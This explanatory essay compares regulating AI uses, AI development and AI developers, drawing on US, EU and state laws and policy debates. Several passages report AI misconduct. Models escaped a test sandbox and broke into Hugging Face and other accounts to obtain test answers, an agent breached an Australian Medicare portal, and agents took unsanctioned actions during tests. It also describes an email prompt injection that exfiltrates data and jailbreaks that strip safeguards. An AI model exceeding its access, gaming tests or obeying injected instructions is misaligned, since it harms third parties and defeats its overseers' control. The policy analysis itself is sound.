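# Regulating AI applications or AI development, and which institutions should do it

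## How one model becomes many products, and where law can step in

Governments regulating artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what the law should govern and who should enforce it, and the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have made different choices. The law could govern what people do with AI systems, how companies build the underlying models, or the companies themselves. The enforcers could be the authorities that already supervise fields such as medicines and banking, a new AI regulator, the American states, or private firms that a government licenses to check developers' work. Both choices became harder with the arrival of general-purpose models, which learn from broad data, can do many different tasks and can go into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

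Suppose a company trains one such model. A software firm builds it into a hiring tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. A health company builds the same model into an app that gives medical advice. The company that trained the model also uses it internally as a coding agent, which writes and runs software with little human oversight. The company that trains the model is the developer. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in a particular setting, and so is a hospital that offers the app to its patients. EU law calls the developer a "provider", and according to OECD Watch's summary, *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, the OECD's guidance for companies calls banks and hospitals "users".

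### From training data to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model. Developers and data workers first collect examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. They can also remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. The model then learns to predict very large amounts of this data in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers rent the chips, but they still choose what goes into the model, and outsiders usually learn little about those choices.

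After the initial training, the developer can train the model further by giving it examples from a particular field, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. At this stage the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. Other firms can do some of this training too. The health company, for example, could train the model on medical images without knowing how the developer built it.

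Customers use systems, which include more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. Whoever assembles the system chooses its filters and the tools it can use. The software firm makes those choices for the hiring tool, and it may never have spoken to anyone on the team that trained the model.

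A developer may use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 heavily in-house before releasing it. The internal version can be quite different from the product. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that customers get a metered, logged service with safeguards, while staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

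A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on machines it controls and sell access, which lets it still update the model or cut off a customer. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone can then download them, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

Control over how a model is used passes down the supply chain, while the developer keeps most of the control over what the model can do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, stress that training establishes a model's capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. The developer, however, cannot foresee most of the uses.

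EU law tries to narrow the gap by making developers give downstream firms documentation on the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and its training data. A downstream firm rarely takes on the developer's own duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original training. The health company would almost certainly stay below that line. (The Commission's reading does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the last word.)

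### Credit scoring, and what generality changed

Regulators had years of experience with AI before general-purpose models arrived, mostly with systems that Wang, Selbst and colleagues call task-specific in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026). The builder of such a system starts with one outcome to predict and past cases in which that outcome is known. In credit scoring, the standard example, the system learns from past borrowers who did or did not repay to predict whether new applicants will.

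American credit law contains a definition made for exactly this kind of object. It sits in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a scoring system counts as statistically sound if it meets four conditions:

- its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period;
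- its builders developed it for the purpose of evaluating creditworthiness;
- they developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods;
- somebody revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

A lender that buys its system from another firm must meet the same conditions. The Federal Reserve (2010) explained that lenders may not score race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, and may score age only in a system that meets the definition. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed the regulation's "effects test", effective 21 July 2026. That test, better known as disparate impact, concerned lending practices whose results fall unequally on different groups.

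The four conditions fit less well when a bank uses a general-purpose model to assess loan applications. Nobody developed the model to evaluate creditworthiness, and no sample of past applicants defines what it learned. The bank could validate the finished tool, but the result would hold only for that tool as configured. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators of a task-specific system know what it is for, can limit the test to the inputs it will receive, and can expect other evaluators to get the same answer. In their account, a general-purpose model has no single task to test against, and changes in instructions or later training can alter its behaviour even on what looks like the same task.

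Bank regulators ran into this in April 2026, when they replaced their guidance on the risks of statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that an effective development process generally begins with "a clear statement of purpose". The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their own risk management for such tools. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI. None of the new guidance is enforceable in itself, though regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

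A credit-scoring model had only one use, so a rule about the model was in practice a rule about that use. Because a general-purpose model has many uses, lawmakers have to choose whether to regulate the model or its uses. Wang and colleagues describe a resulting split between people who want entirely new laws and institutions for general-purpose AI and those who would adapt existing law.

### What triggers a rule, and who enforces it

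*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the three kinds of triggers for regulation in the debate. Application rules, or use-based regulation, apply when somebody uses an AI system for a certain purpose, such as choosing whom to hire. Development rules, or model-based regulation, apply when a company builds or holds a powerful general-purpose model, whatever anyone later does with it. Legislators have usually identified such models by the amount of computation used to train them. Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of one of its own features. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

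Actual statutes combine these approaches. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers developers based on the models they train, then varies their duties by company revenue. Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue have lighter disclosure duties, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish a rule's trigger, which determines whom the rule covers, from what the rule requires. A company covered by a spending trigger might have to test each of its models, vet its staff, or just publish its safety procedures. How strict a rule is need not depend on how many companies it covers.

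The choice of who enforces a rule is separate from the choice of what triggers it, though people often merge the two and assume that regulating models means founding an AI agency. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a model trigger and would have relied on the state's attorney general to seek damages. The EU's AI Act also has a model trigger, but the European Commission enforces the resulting duties and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. In the United States, the level of government also matters, because federal law can displace state law, an effect lawyers call preemption.

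Most countries have created few new institutions to regulate AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Four in five of the responsible bodies they found had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

### The same model in three places

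If the hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the employer can compare the rankings with the applications and stop relying on the tool. The software firm can test the tool and change how it works. The developer can try to reduce bias in the model generally, but it does not know the job, the applicants or the cut-off score. An application rule, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring, applies to the employer, and also to the software firm if the drafters included it. Neither a development rule nor an entity-based rule aimed at catastrophic risks would cover this harm.

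Application rules can also be too broad. In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to employment and other opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill's definition of a decision was broad enough to cover an employer who asks a language model to help draft a job description.

In the medical app, the harm might be a dangerous dose that the model made up. Responsibility is more evenly spread here. The health company can restrict the questions the app will answer, connect it to a checked database and test it on known cases, and a hospital can have a clinician review the advice. But the tendency to fabricate comes with the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques do not reduce failure rates to the level many high-stakes settings require. An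 application rule enforced by a medical regulator would apply to the health company. A development rule could help indirectly by requiring the developer to tell the health company where the model is weak. Rules are harder to apply when a patient skips the app and asks the developer's own chatbot, because no health company is involved. Whether a rule on medical products covers the chatbot may depend on whether the rule defines those products by the purpose they are sold for or by how people use them.

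Only the developer can prevent the coding agent from weakening a security check on the developer's servers or introducing a flaw into the code that will train the next model, and perhaps only the developer will ever know if it does. Kwon and Casper observe that internal products, unlike released ones, leave no traces in user reports or press coverage. Accidents can also happen before a product is launched. Schwab and colleagues cite disclosures from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

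An application rule reaches the coding agent only if lawmakers list software work inside an AI company among the regulated uses. A development rule reaches it only if the duty begins before release, and on this the texts differ:

- **California and New York.** SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use explicitly, though Kwon and Casper found key terms such as "extensively" undefined in each. Under SB 53 the largest developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use in a published framework, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*.
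- **The US Congress.** Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025, enforcement would begin only when a developer releases a system externally.
- **The European Union.** Pistillo regards coverage as an open question. The Commission's own reading brings in internal use that is essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affects people's rights in the Union.

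An entity-based rule would cover the developer whether or not it had released the model. It could also cover dangers that are not properties of any model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

People who favour a given trigger also tend to favour a particular enforcer. The pairings below are common in the debate, but other combinations are possible.

| Position | What triggers the rule | Institution its holders usually prefer |
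|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses | A use such as hiring, lending or medical advice | Existing sector regulators and the courts |
| Regulate development | Building or holding a powerful general-purpose model | A cross-cutting AI regulator, responsible for AI in every sector |
| Regulate companies | A feature of the developer, such as yearly spending on AI research | A national authority that oversees the whole firm, much as bank supervisors do |
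| Regulate both uses and models | Either a use or a model | A central office for models and national authorities for uses, as in the EU |
| Regulate developers, with the checking outside government | A model or a company feature | Independent verification organisations: private bodies that a government accredits to check safety practices |

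## The case for regulating uses and leaving model development alone

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wants lawmakers to decide what outcomes they want from medical devices, lending software or self-driving cars, and to regulate those applications rather than the technology inside them. In a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI, he compared AI to Nikola Tesla's electric motor. Motors go into many products, and his examples in Time magazine were a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb. An inspector of dialysis machines knows what the machine has to do and how it could hurt a patient, but someone inspecting only the motor cannot tell which of these products it will power.

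The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng (2024) notes that a real customer who wants help writing a product review and a spammer who wants a fake one may type the same request, and he does not see how a model could tell them apart. He praises the Federal Trade Commission for banning fake reviews without targeting the companies whose models can write them. He also backs the DEFIANCE Act, which had passed the Senate but not the House when he wrote. The bill would impose civil penalties for making and spreading sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, whether the culprit used an image model or Microsoft Paint.

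Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs a lab called Answer.AI, applied this reasoning to liability in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), a response to the vetoed California bill. He argues that the creator of a model cannot rule out misuse, just as the developer of a web browser or a calculator cannot, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) republished. He expects that if the law holds creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such tools. He would regulate the use of AI where the stakes are high, as in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

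Howard's longer essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), recommends regulating systems, which lie between the model and its use. He later added an update saying that SB 1047's definition of artificial intelligence had been meant to cover systems, and that the problems he had found came from a drafting error.

### Existing law, small firms and copied weights

Much of what people fear from AI is already illegal. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, cites laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices, none of which exempts AI. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that HIPAA, the American health-privacy statute, has governed AI tools that handle patient data, although Congress passed it before hospitals used algorithms widely. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share information.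 The White House has also recommended relying on existing regulators.

Perault argues from history that no single law governs how companies build computers, and that lawmakers regulated websites and browsers but not the protocols that carry web pages and email. The record is more mixed. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* replies that the makers of food, medicines and buildings often have to test their products before release, and that AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. If so, existing law already applies to model development, because injured people can sue a careless developer, though it is unclear how far back up the supply chain a court would trace a harm.

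Perault's other main argument is that rules on development would reduce competition. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, but a startup cannot, so customers would have fewer models to choose from. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and has a financial interest in whether development is regulated. The firm, known as a16z, had told SB 1047's author in 2024 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Howard disclosed an interest too, since his lab does AI research and development and is registered to do business in California.

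These interests are a reason to check the claim, which holds only for some rules. Drafters can exempt small developers. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, legislators amended SB 1047 to cover only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, a sum few startups spend. Rules on uses can also hurt small organisations. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, for example, has no exemption for small ones.

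Ng notes that people get around a model's guardrails with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat them, or by further training an open-weight model. A rule that requires safeguards in an open-weight model therefore governs the copy the developer uploads but has little effect on the copies others make. Wang and colleagues add that these models cross borders easily, while whether it is legal to train or use them varies by country.

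Ng concludes that the law should pursue the person who does harm, but the same facts can support a different conclusion. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants any control over the model itself has to act before release. Rules on uses also work best against deployers that are easy to identify and have a reputation to protect, such as banks and employers, and less well against an anonymous criminal running a downloaded copy.

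### Why a general-purpose model makes a poor target

Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, Microsoft Research, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Brown, give the fullest scholarly version of this position. They object that legislators applied tools made for task-specific systems, like the credit scores in the previous section, to general-purpose models, though they don't oppose AI law in general. A New Mexico bill, for instance, would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. Unlike a credit score, a paragraph from a language model has no identifiable factors of that sort.

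They find four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI, beginning with generality. Task-specific systems mostly helped people make decisions about others in hiring, lending or tenant screening. The risks were similar in each field, so the same protections (notice, an explanation, a ban on discrimination) made sense in all of them. No single regulatory goal covers everything a general-purpose model can do. It can also write children's stories, which raise questions about suitable content; draft legal documents, which may contain invented facts or leak client information; and write code, which may have security holes.

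These uses still share the technical make-up of the model, such as its size and the computation used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The rules are broad because they apply to a model however it is used, and shallow because they can address only what a regulator can observe without knowing the setting. A compute threshold might catch a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot trained with little computation.

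Technical definitions also encourage evasion. European legislation on genetically modified crops covered plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to mutagenesis, in which chemicals or radiation cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops had commercially useful traits but, according to Wang and colleagues, may pose comparable or greater risks.

General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate than applications because there is no single task to test. Evaluators instead test capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores are only loosely related to performance in real work. Testing a model on its own also leaves out the people and institutions around it, an error that Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap". SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially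 enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues argue that the answer depends on users, implementation choices and organisational procedures that the developer cannot see. Similarly, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), nobody can test in advance what an AI agent will do with a tool that does not yet exist.

This objection applies more strongly to some tests than others. No laboratory test will predict how often a medical app gives dangerous advice in a busy clinic. But a test can show that a model can write working attack code, which matters even if nobody knows who will ask for such code. Failing to find that ability is weaker evidence, because a later tool or prompt might bring it out.

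General-purpose models have also raised issues in areas of law that task-specific AI seldom touched. Wang and colleagues list copyright in outputs, defamation, fraud with cloned voices, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each area has its own experts and attitude to risk. Copyright lawyers argue over authorship and fair use, while weapons control has long favoured prevention even when the risk is uncertain. A single AI statute would blur these differences and could leave out the people who know each field best.

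The last difference is that the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know the customer or the purpose, while the builder of a task-specific system usually knew both. This matters because liability in most cases depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and courts do not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone.

Under American product liability law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective or if the maker takes a substantial role in integrating it into the larger product. Applying this rule requires a court to distinguish the component from the rest of the product. After another firm has fine-tuned a model and built it into an application, the court may have to reconstruct every change, at great expense, to find what caused the harm. Wang and colleagues do not think this excuses developers, because they are few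 and keep control over core components and the systems they release.

### Three recommendations, including a last resort

Their main recommendation is that regulators should choose targets by what AI systems are for and what results from using them. They also set out when a technical trigger, such as training compute, is acceptable. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- a rule that ignores the technology would be impractical for the risk in question;
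- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or the way it is configured;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

One possible exception to regulating only uses is a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people, because the harm is immediate and easy to cause at scale. Another is for catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon. Punishment afterwards may come too late for those, and Wang and colleagues compare them to nuclear safety, where governments regulate the materials and facilities directly. Anyone who cites the paper as a case for leaving development alone has to address this exception. Wang and colleagues hold a strong presumption in favour of regulating uses, but they would consider setting it aside for the most dangerous capabilities.

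The remaining recommendation is to look at the whole "risk chain", the series of steps from a harmful intention to actual harm. For example, someone who wants to attack people with a pathogen has to form a biological idea, turn it into data such as a genome, make a live organism from the data, and then grow, test and spread it. AI might help a great deal with the early steps and much less with the later ones, which need materials, equipment and a laboratory.

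A regulator would list the obstacles at each step, find out which existing laws rely on them, and ask how AI could weaken those obstacles. A law that controls dangerous materials may still work when AI makes knowledge easier to obtain. Governments can supplement it by screening orders for biological materials, licensing researchers or securing laboratories. Removing sensitive methods from published papers would be less effective, since a model might supply what the editors removed. AI could also defeat controls on materials by finding a way to make a weapon from unrestricted ingredients. The method can therefore support regulating the model or regulating something else, depending on which obstacles remain effective.

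### What Texas and Colorado asked of deployers

Rules on uses tend to look more burdensome once someone drafts them. HB 1709, the Texas bill mentioned in the previous section, is a good test because its full text is available. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced it, covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision" in any of thirteen areas, including employment, housing, insurance, healthcare and transport.

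Under HB 1709, an employer that bought an AI hiring tool would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination and adopt a risk management policy before using the tool. It would also have had to write an impact assessment every year, and another within ninety days of any substantial modification. The assessment would have had to cover the tool's purpose, discrimination risks, inputs and outputs, known limitations, monitoring by the employer, and cybersecurity. If the tool dealt with consumers directly, the employer would have had to tell them at the start that it was AI and which factors it would use. The attorney general could have fined a firm $50,000 to $100,000 for each ordinary violation it had not corrected within 30 days of a warning.

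In January 2025, before his paper with Ramakrishnan, Dean Ball calculated in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that a single hire could require seven assessments. He assumed a separate AI tool for each of these tasks: writing the job description, placing advertisements, screening out bots, filtering applicants, scheduling interviews, reading résumés and setting the salary. He put the possible fines at $350,000 to $1.4 million.

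Ball's count depends on a contestable reading of the bill, which defined a substantial factor as one that is likely to change the outcome and that weighs more heavily than any other. A scheduling tool rarely weighs that much in the choice of whom to hire. Ball's reading works if each step in hiring counts as a separate decision, because the tool may then be the main factor in one of them, but the bill did not settle whether each step counts. The bill let one assessment cover a comparable set of systems, which could have reduced the number of assessments. Its definition of "consumer" excluded people acting in an employment context, so its coverage of job applicants was also unclear.

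The bill exempted businesses that the federal Small Business Administration defines as small. Ball and Ramakrishnan overlook this exemption when they illustrate the bill's burdens with a small business that advertises a job on social media, though the example would work for a larger employer. A cautious firm might also write unnecessary assessments because it could not tell when the bill required them.

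HB 1709 never became law. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* reports that Capriglione rewrote the proposal in March 2025 after criticism from business and free-market groups, shifting its focus to government use of AI. Governor Greg Abbott signed the replacement, HB 149, on 22 June 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Littler. For private companies, it prohibits specific harms, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or crime with AI. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the new text ties violations to intent and drops the duty of care, the notices and the impact assessments. A hiring tool that unintentionally ranks women lower would probably not violate it, though employment discrimination law might still apply.

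Colorado got further, passing a similar law in 2024. The Colorado AI Act would have required companies that built or used "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it called for annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to another firm, Lowenstein Sandler.

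The act was replaced before then. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. The state joined xAI in asking for a pause in enforcement. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

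The new law drops the duty of care and the assessments. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about a person in fields such as employment, lending, insurance or healthcare. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an employer using the hiring tool would have to tell applicants so, though a prominent public notice would be enough. If the employer rejected someone, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant could then ask the employer to correct wrong personal data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, to have the decision reviewed by someone with the authority to change it.

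Developers also have duties, such as documenting intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data for deployers. The law exempts a developer whose product ends up in such a tool without the developer's actual knowledge. That exemption matters for companies that sell general-purpose models to thousands of customers, and it closely follows Howard's reasoning. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

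SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that it applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits. The state may not be able to enforce it from that day, because the court's order extends to any replacement passed in the same session and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on a further motion from xAI. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October that enforcement was still on hold.

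Even the slimmer version has drawn objections. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked Colorado for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. He also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost businesses. The Chamber lobbies for those businesses, but it is right that evidence is lacking. Neither HB 1709 nor Colorado's 2024 act has applied to any company, so claims about their burden rest on readings of the text.

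### Which kind of rule slows adoption more

Those readings have nevertheless persuaded some opponents of heavy regulation that rules on uses are more burdensome than rules on the technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that regulating by use often reaches much further than regulating a technology, even though it sounds friendlier to markets. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that a rule on uses requires checks and paperwork from everyone, while the developer can handle a rule on the technology and leave its customers free.

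Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how the burden could slow adoption. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, whereas HB 1709 would have reached every business in Texas above the small-business limit that used AI in a covered decision. Many of those firms would have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers find hard, and some might have given up on AI. Others would have let only senior management decide how to use it. The economic gains from a general-purpose technology come largely from ordinary staff trying it out in their own work, so that kind of central control could be costly even if nobody paid a fine. Less adoption would also mean less revenue for developers, whom rules on uses are supposed to leave alone. (Whether rules on development slow progress as well is a separate empirical question.)

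Ball answered Hammond in a 2024 newsletter post, *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, by distinguishing rules on uses from rules on conduct. A use rule singles out AI in a particular setting. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical and safety purposes, although a manager may lawfully infer an employee's emotions from their face. A conduct rule prohibits an act such as fraud or theft, whatever the means. Ball wanted to rely on conduct rules and update them where AI makes new crimes possible. A commenter under the post, evidently Hammond, accepted the distinction but argued that it didn't address his point, because conduct law is broader still and has no bearing on whether a compute threshold is a good way to identify frontier labs for oversight.

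Given the distinction, part of the case for regulating uses still holds. Ng's examples, rules against fake reviews and sexual deepfakes, govern conduct and require no assessment from anyone who follows them. Texas ended up close to that model. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice the harm before the rules can be enforced. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software ranked her, let alone that it also ranked other women low. Colorado's notices address that problem and cost less than yearly assessments. They look like the better compromise, although they are still untested in practice.

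A legislature that wants to protect job applicants needs a law on discrimination, whatever it decides about frontier models. Rules on development therefore cannot replace rules on uses in hiring, although the comparison of burdens also assumes that they could.

A law on uses also does little to help when the danger comes from the model and the user cannot detect it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that deceives or blackmails its users. Training may have produced that tendency long before any customer signed a contract, so it would make little sense to require the victim to prevent it.

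## The case for regulating the development of the most capable models

People who want to regulate developers start from dangers that arise in training and that deployers cannot remove. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made this case early in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The 24 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though their employers did not necessarily agree with them. The researchers valued sector rules but expected them to miss some of the gravest risks.

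They were concerned with general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, spreading disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control. They wrote "could" because most of the precautions they wanted have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They left out narrow systems, even deadly ones. Someone who builds a model to find the most toxic molecules knows what it is for, so existing law, or a small change to it, can cover that case.

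### Three problems that start with the model

A developer can release a model without knowing what it can do, which Anderljung and colleagues call the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error in training falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real, but developers can miss capabilities even if they are not, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task and its abilities can keep growing after release. Users discovered that models solve problems better when prompted to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator and a search engine can do more than the same model alone. Criminals may also be the ones to discover a new skill, and rules on how hospitals and banks use AI would not cover them.

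Developers also struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, which is the deployment safety problem. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send the user's private data elsewhere when it reads the message. Every email assistant built on a model with this weakness inherits it. Each firm that builds one can add its own filters, but only the developer can retrain the shared model. A handful of frontier developers could therefore fix weaknesses that thousands of deployers would otherwise have to work around.

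That reasoning has a limit, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, because whether an output is harmful may depend on facts that nobody can see during development, as in Ng's example of fake reviews. The developer's advantage is greatest with weaknesses that every copy of the model shares, and with skills that few legitimate customers need.

The third problem, proliferation, is that dangerous capabilities spread. A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted the weights on public websites. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Anderljung and colleagues warn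 that these cases may not be typical. They add that thieves can take a model before its release, when rules on its use do not yet apply.

A sceptic could use the same examples to argue that if rivals catch up within a year or two anyway, a rule on the leading developers only delays the spread of a capability. Anderljung and colleagues think the delay is worth having. They compare it to keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has released a fix, and they want governments to use the time to prepare, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences.

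"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed that governments help write safety standards for frontier developers, require information from them, and enforce the standards, with licensing only for the riskiest activities. The standards would include risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring afterwards. The paper also warned that rules made too early could lock in bad practices, burden safety research and entrench the largest companies. It did not treat any model released by then as dangerous enough to threaten public safety on the scale it was addressing.

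### The break-ins of June and July 2026

Three years later OpenAI described an event in one of its own tests as "an unprecedented cyber incident". The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the attack.

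OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attempting risky attacks. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. They also got into accounts on four other services. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

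In June an OpenAI agent had also broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays within the Australian government too.

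An application rule would probably have covered neither case. In the Hugging Face case, the models were being used only for the test. The Medicare portal belongs to a health scheme, but a rule on AI in healthcare applies to organisations that deploy AI, and here the scheme was the victim. A legislature could add "testing a model's hacking ability" to a list of regulated uses, but that would in effect regulate development.

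The case for rules on conduct, which Ball prefers to rules on use, is stronger. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, and *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, considers how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when AI does it. But criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Civil law may be more useful. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

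A lawsuit, however, comes only after the damage and needs a defendant, and Hugging Face could not name one when it disclosed the attack. A development rule could have required OpenAI to contain such tests better, to decide beforehand what would make it stop one, and to report a failure quickly. The rule could not have guaranteed that the staff on call made the right decision. The two break-ins are good evidence that a model can do harm outside any regulated use, but they don't establish how bad that harm could get, because both were far smaller than the disasters Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

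### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California had already tried to write such a rule. Scott Wiener's SB 1047 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute in addition to the $100 million cost threshold. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text in AGORA's online archive of AI policy, would have imposed duties starting before training. The developer would first have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control.

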